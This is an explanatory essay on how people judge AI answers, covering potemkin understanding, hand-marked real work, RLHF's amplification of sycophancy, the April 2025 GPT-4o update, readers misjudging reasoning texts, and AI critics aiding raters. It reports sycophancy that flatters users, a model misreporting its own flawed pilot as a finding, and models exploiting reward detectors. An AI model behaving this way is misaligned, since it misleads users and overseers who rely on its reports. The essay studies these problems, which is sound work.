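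In one example, a user tries two models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not the easier single-variable calculus. The user correctly decides to give the first model only arithmetic, but she concludes that the second is good at all mathematics and gives it all three kinds of question. If there are equally many of each, a third of the second model's answers will be wrong, while the first will make no mistakes.

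The more able model still gives her twice as many right answers, so whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If there are *n* questions of each kind, and a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −*c*, then the limited model is worth *n* to her and the more able one 2*n* − *cn*. She does better with the limited model when *c* is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer harms her more than a right one helps.

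To learn how people generalise from a language model's answers, Vafa and colleagues asked participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects from law to mathematics. For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate, so they don't assume that one good answer proves ability in everything. The changes they did make followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict.

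The researchers used these predictions to estimate how various models would perform on the questions people would choose to give them. Larger models did better when mistakes had minor consequences, but models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones when the consequences were serious, because a few good answers made people overconfident about the rest. These results come from simulated choices, and later models have fewer of the unexpected failures that misled people. But users may also get less practice in noticing such failures as they become rarer.

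### Tests made for people

Examinations rely on generalisation too. A driving test covers a few streets, and the examiner assumes that someone who can drive on those can drive on others. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) says that using human ability tests to measure AI is common but fundamentally misleading.

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues made the objection precise in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). Treat a way of understanding a concept as a function *f* that decides, for every possible example, whether the concept applies. Let *f*\* be the correct function, and let *H* be the set of all the ways in which people understand or misunderstand the concept. A good test for people is a small set of questions *S* such that

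if *h* is in *H* and *h* = *f*\* on every question in *S*, then *h* = *f*\* everywhere.

Anyone who can make only human errors must understand the concept to pass the test. But a machine whose function lies outside *H* may answer every question in *S* correctly without understanding the concept, and still go wrong elsewhere in a way no person would. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

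In their example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that it didn't. A person who could explain the scheme and spot the mistake would be very unlikely to make it.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. They then measured how often a model that had defined a concept correctly failed to use it, on a scale where 0 means no failures and 1 means doing no better than chance. The average was 0.55 for classifying examples, and 0.40 both for producing new examples and for editing existing ones. Since guessing would get half of the classifications right, 0.55 corresponds to wrong answers on about 28% of them.

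The argument depends on people being able to apply the concepts they can define. Many students can define a sonnet but not write one, so failures to produce examples are weaker evidence than failures to recognise them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current ones. Still, for any machine, a high mark on a human test supports a claim of general understanding only if the machine's errors resemble people's.

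Researchers can also look for evidence of how a model reaches its answers. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play a repeated game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk and an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to the player, so players could do better by anticipating its next move. When the researchers told Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict that move before choosing its own, its average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4. But its predictions were worse than guessing, so anyone who graded it on payoff alone would have wrongly concluded that it had learned to predict its opponent's moves.

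The same instruction worked differently with GPT-4.1, whose predictions were better than chance. Its payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8, about as high as people's, so a test without the instruction would have badly underrated it. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent and beat the human average.

### Single tries and consistency

Current models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes can still be surprising. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran each one several times.

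On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%. Some fall is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). But users who rely on a model for routine work need this consistency, and they can learn little about it from one good answer.

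A single failure is just as misleading. The five best models solved every family of questions at least once, so they rarely lacked the ability altogether. Someone who posts a picture of a miscounted mug as proof that AI can't count is also generalising from one answer. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models had got its original version wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

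People get some questions about images wrong that models get right. *HumanVQA* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about pictures with people's most common answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 28 questions that people got right, while people missed at least 32 that it got right. On 18 questions, the eleven strongest models of one type were all correct, but at most half of the people were. A test built only from questions that people find easy would leave out these 18.

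### Marking real work by hand

The research organisation Epoch AI has tried grading models as it would grade its own staff. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff had a list of requirements for each task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

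They counted this as failure because they would have rejected or sent back all of that work if it had come from a colleague. The requirements a model meets may also be the easy ones. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that allowed the tested models too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reader could easily have believed this without examining the set-up to find the mistake.

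Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models produced work that met the standard for employees, even though two of them topped Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

Hand marking also has weaknesses. The tasks came from a single organisation, and some requirements reflect its house style. For instance, Fable 5.1 lost marks for a cluttered chart after seeing many examples of the simpler charts Epoch prefers. A client with different tastes might have minded the clutter less, though a designer who ignored the examples would also have lost marks.

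### Does seeing a mind make people take advice?

The evidence doesn't support the idea that graders trust a chatbot's answers more if they think it has a mind. In Colombatto's study, people followed ChatGPT's advice more if they thought it was intelligent, but not if they thought it was conscious. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the companion video didn't make viewers rely more on a model's answers. People seem to consider how likely a chatbot is to be right, which has little to do with whether it has feelings.

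Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after reading the model's answers. In 82% of cases they chose the same answer as the model. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time.

The models were right about half the time overall but only 39% of the time when these people overruled them, so people tended to overrule the weaker answers. They also knew something about the subject, because they did better than the 20% or so they would have scored by picking blindly among the other three options. But on average they would have done better still by accepting the model's answer.

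### Grades that are too low

Graders can also mark AI answers down for reasons unrelated to their quality. People rate the same text lower when it is labelled as AI-generated, and Hosking's raters suspected cautious answers of containing errors that weren't there. An answer that expresses doubt can therefore lose marks, even though such expressions helped Steyvers's participants recognise wrong answers.

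The choice of tasks can have the same effect. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. Removing the task makes sense for a test of what models still can't do, but the average score then leaves out work a model has already mastered. If testers keep replacing such tasks with harder ones, the average can stay the same while the models improve.

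## Human raters in the training and oversight of AI

Developers train chatbots to give the kinds of answers people prefer, so whatever misleads raters can become part of how a chatbot talks. If a rater working for an AI developer chooses the worse of two answers, the mistake may influence a future chatbot, whereas the same mistake by a visitor to Chatbot Arena makes a ranking slightly less accurate.

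### From choices to rewards

Preference training starts with a language model that can already answer questions and moves it towards answers people like. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a second program that gives any answer A a score r(A), so that the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible:

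P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula behind Chatbot Arena's ranking, applied to single answers instead of whole chatbots. Finally, the chatbot answers many more requests, the reward model scores its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose a user with a cold is afraid of missing her sister's wedding and thinks antibiotics will cure her in time. A plain, correct answer would be "Antibiotics don't work on colds." A wrong but attentive one would be "It's natural to worry about missing your sister's wedding. Antibiotics should clear this up in time." If the plain answer scores 1.0 and the attentive one 1.2, raters choose the wrong answer about 55% of the time (1/(1 + e^−0.2)).

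A preference of 55 to 45 looks harmless, but training can enlarge it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised version in which training raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The trained model's probability of giving an answer is then proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(βr),

where β measures how hard training pushes. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would give the wrong one 55% of the time with β = 1, 73% with β = 5 and 88% with β = 10. If it had begun by giving the wrong answer only 1% of the time, β = 10 would raise this to about 7%. Preference training can therefore make a chatbot wrong more often while making its answers more popular with raters.

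### The feedback loop

Raters prefer the attentive answer because its first sentence, which mentions the wedding, looks like understanding. A friend who mentioned the wedding would have understood why the cold matters, and that would be some reason to trust the friend's advice. If raters reward such sentences, the next version of the chatbot will produce more of them, and the people who rate that version will face a stronger cue than the first raters. Their choices then help to train the version after that.

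The loop may slow down by itself. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so once every answer opens with sympathy, that opening no longer determines which answer raters prefer. They would then choose on other grounds, unless they kept preferring still warmer answers. Researchers have mostly tested the parts of this loop separately, beginning with what raters reward.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

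Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 choices that raters made between pairs of answers for the AI company Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then estimated how much each feature influenced the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

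The researchers then tested 266 common misconceptions. Raters chose between a sycophantic answer, which agreed with a mistaken user, and a correct answer that explained the mistake. They mostly chose the correct one, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The test was severe because raters couldn't look anything up and the researchers had picked the most persuasive of 4,096 sycophantic answers.

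The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

Later studies show a weaker and less uniform preference. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation.

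Agreeing with a user is often correct, so in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement before counting agreement as a fault. In Anthropic's data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

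Among the pairs in Anthropic's data that differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak, but the advantage is larger than in the antibiotics example. The preference also depends on who rates the answers and how. When users made invalid moral claims, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own requests, while raters in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

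Shapira and colleagues suspect that bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because a mistaken user will tend to prefer an answer that repeats the mistake. They haven't tested this directly, but they found that on roughly 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistaken belief, publicly available reward models gave answers that agreed with the user a higher average score than corrections. Choosing the highest-scoring answers increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. The others were the majority, which is a fair point in defense of human rating.

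### What users like

People who use a chatbot for themselves seem to reward agreement more clearly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, in which participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality and trusted the sycophantic model more.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. Asked to choose, 54.6% said they would like to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

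The sycophantic and neutral chatbots had the same instructions about tone and style and differed only in how they treated the user's views, so agreement alone made the sycophantic one seem to understand better. In a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, users of both chatbots felt increasingly understood, but the increase was larger with the sycophantic one. That chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it was not getting to know its users, though they may have learned to explain themselves better.

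In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the fourth no special instructions. The columns below come from two tests, one with neutral questions and one in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

| Version | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure |
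|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | 53% | 82% |
| **No special instructions** | 54% | 60% |
| **Mildly sycophantic** | 54% | 45% |
| **Strongly sycophantic** | 54% | 9% |

Another 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of these versions. The objective version averaged 3.66 out of 5 for respect, and the strongly sycophantic one averaged 4.47. Satisfaction was also lowest with the objective version. Questions such as whether to adopt a four-day week have no agreed answer, so these ratings don't show that people preferred wrong answers. The objective version may also have expressed disagreement less tactfully.

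Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the ordinary model. This is some evidence that the loop can stop reinforcing itself, since the ordinary model already agreed with users so often that more agreement did not improve its ratings.

Users may not notice the harm a chatbot does by agreeing with them. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people who worked on technical problems with a more or a less sycophantic chatbot rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. One participant brought a mistaken theory to the less sycophantic chatbot, which correctly identified the problem as overfitting, where a model learns its training examples too closely. The participant was not convinced and rated the chatbot lower for reliability.

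### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had not measured how much each change contributed, so the episode is weaker evidence against thumbs-up ratings than many retellings suggest.

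OpenAI released the update after automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour went against the company's own written rules for its models.

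User feedback also helped OpenAI to recognise the problem within two days of the full release. A person can enjoy one flattering answer but object after receiving many over a weekend. In its first statement, which Willison quoted on his blog, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The company later promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

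### Sycophancy before preference training

Raters may be less to blame than this history suggests. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three small models whose developers had released every stage. They ran three tests on each model, for nine comparisons in all. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

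Much of the sycophancy was present after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Raters could still have contributed to it through those examples, as well as through their ratings. OpenAI describes using example answers written by people or by existing models, and if an existing model has learned to please raters, a new model can pick up the habit by imitating it.

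Inappropriate agreement can come from the prompt as well as from training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a matching profile of the user just before a question increased such agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models, although no rater's choice changed between the two conditions.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and people who oversee them often read it as a record of how the model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in this reasoning influenced later ones. To measure influence, the researchers removed one earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced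 it.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Participants saw the model's reasoning up to the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" and had to pick the influential sentence from four earlier ones. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model started to write something else. Removing the more obvious choice, a sentence that repeats the length of a sprint, made no real difference, presumably because the length was still in the question.

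Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 such questions. They got 29% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got more than 48%. People who spent longer on a question did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time.

Participants scored 37.8% with one model, DeepSeek-R1, and 20.9% with the other, Qwen-3, so some models' reasoning is easier to follow than others'. The Qwen-3 score is worse than guessing. Participants may have looked for sentences with related content, as they would in a person's argument, and this may have consistently misled them.

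The problems were simple school mathematics, and the test measured influence on a single sentence that may not have affected the final answer. A safety researcher who finds a stated plan to cheat doesn't need to know which earlier sentence led to it. But someone who concludes from a sensible argument that the model reached its answer that way is making the kind of inference participants got wrong.

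### Better questions and better raters

Developers can help raters by asking about accuracy and manner separately. They could then give accuracy more weight, so that a kind remark couldn't make up for bad medical advice. The PARRY experiments suggest that separate ratings can help, because psychiatrists who couldn't tell the program from human patients still rated its comprehension lower.

People also recognise sycophancy when a questionnaire asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of highly sycophantic chatbots and less sycophantic ones differed by 2.32 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random person who rated a highly sycophantic chatbot would report more sycophancy than one who rated a less sycophantic chatbot about 95% of the time. The researchers designed the chatbots to differ, so subtler flattery would be harder to spot.

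Ibrahim and colleagues similarly found that people rated a sycophantic chatbot much higher for emotional support and validation, but not for practical advice and new perspectives. None of this shows how much asking raters separate questions would improve a trained model. Separate questions also can't help a rater who doesn't know whether antibiotics work on colds. The raters in Hosking's study also let an answer's irrelevance affect their judgement of its accuracy.

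Specialists can correct some of these mistakes. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) examined replies to people who had described their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one online worker thought it validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The 48% depends partly on how many workers judged each reply, since one dissenting worker was enough for a conversation to count.

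Specialists also disagree on hard cases. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject experts who sorted texts into categories agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that language models classified consistently, but only 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed.

### Help from other models

A language model can also look for errors for a rater. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code, so the researchers knew what a good review should find. CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, caught substantially more of these bugs than experienced contractors, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

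The results on inserted bugs are better evidence than the 63% preference rate, because a critique can win votes by sounding thorough. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how accurately people and an AI system could check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini.

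| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Individual people** | 75.1% |
| **Majority vote of several people** | 80.6% |
| **AI system** | 87.7% |
| **AI system, with people deciding where it was unsure** | 89.3% |
| **The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found** | 91.3% |

The AI system made low-confidence judgements on 280 sentences. It got 60.5% of those right, while people got 71.3%, so letting people decide them added about 30 correct judgements, or 1.6% of the total. People were less accurate than the system overall, but they caught errors that it missed.

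When people saw the AI system's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. They did better when the help was limited to its search results and selected evidence. But this advantage disappeared as the raters gained practice, so a developer would have to keep testing whether the help still worked.

Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the bias by itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with AI judges told to reward values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when the judges were told to play those values down. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

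### Checks and penalties

A program can check some answers without a human rater, for example by running code to see whether it works or by verifying a mathematical proof step by step. Sounding attentive doesn't help an answer pass these checks. If the checks test the right thing, they remove the rater's taste from the reward.

Training a model on answers that a machine can check does not necessarily stop it from flattering people in other conversations. Yang and colleagues studied three models, two of which went through this training as a further stage. The sycophancy scores of those two rose in five of six comparisons, though three of the rises were less than two percentage points. This is most likely because such checks cover tasks like mathematics, where the user seldom has an opinion to agree with.

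Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. In the antibiotics example, a penalty of 0.2 would cancel the wrong answer's advantage, so training would no longer favour that answer. The method requires detecting such agreement reliably, which is difficult when an answer only hints at it. A model might also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

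Developers also need to choose test questions that can reveal the problem. An automated check of answers to neutral questions alone would have shown almost no difference between Naveed and Fain's four versions.
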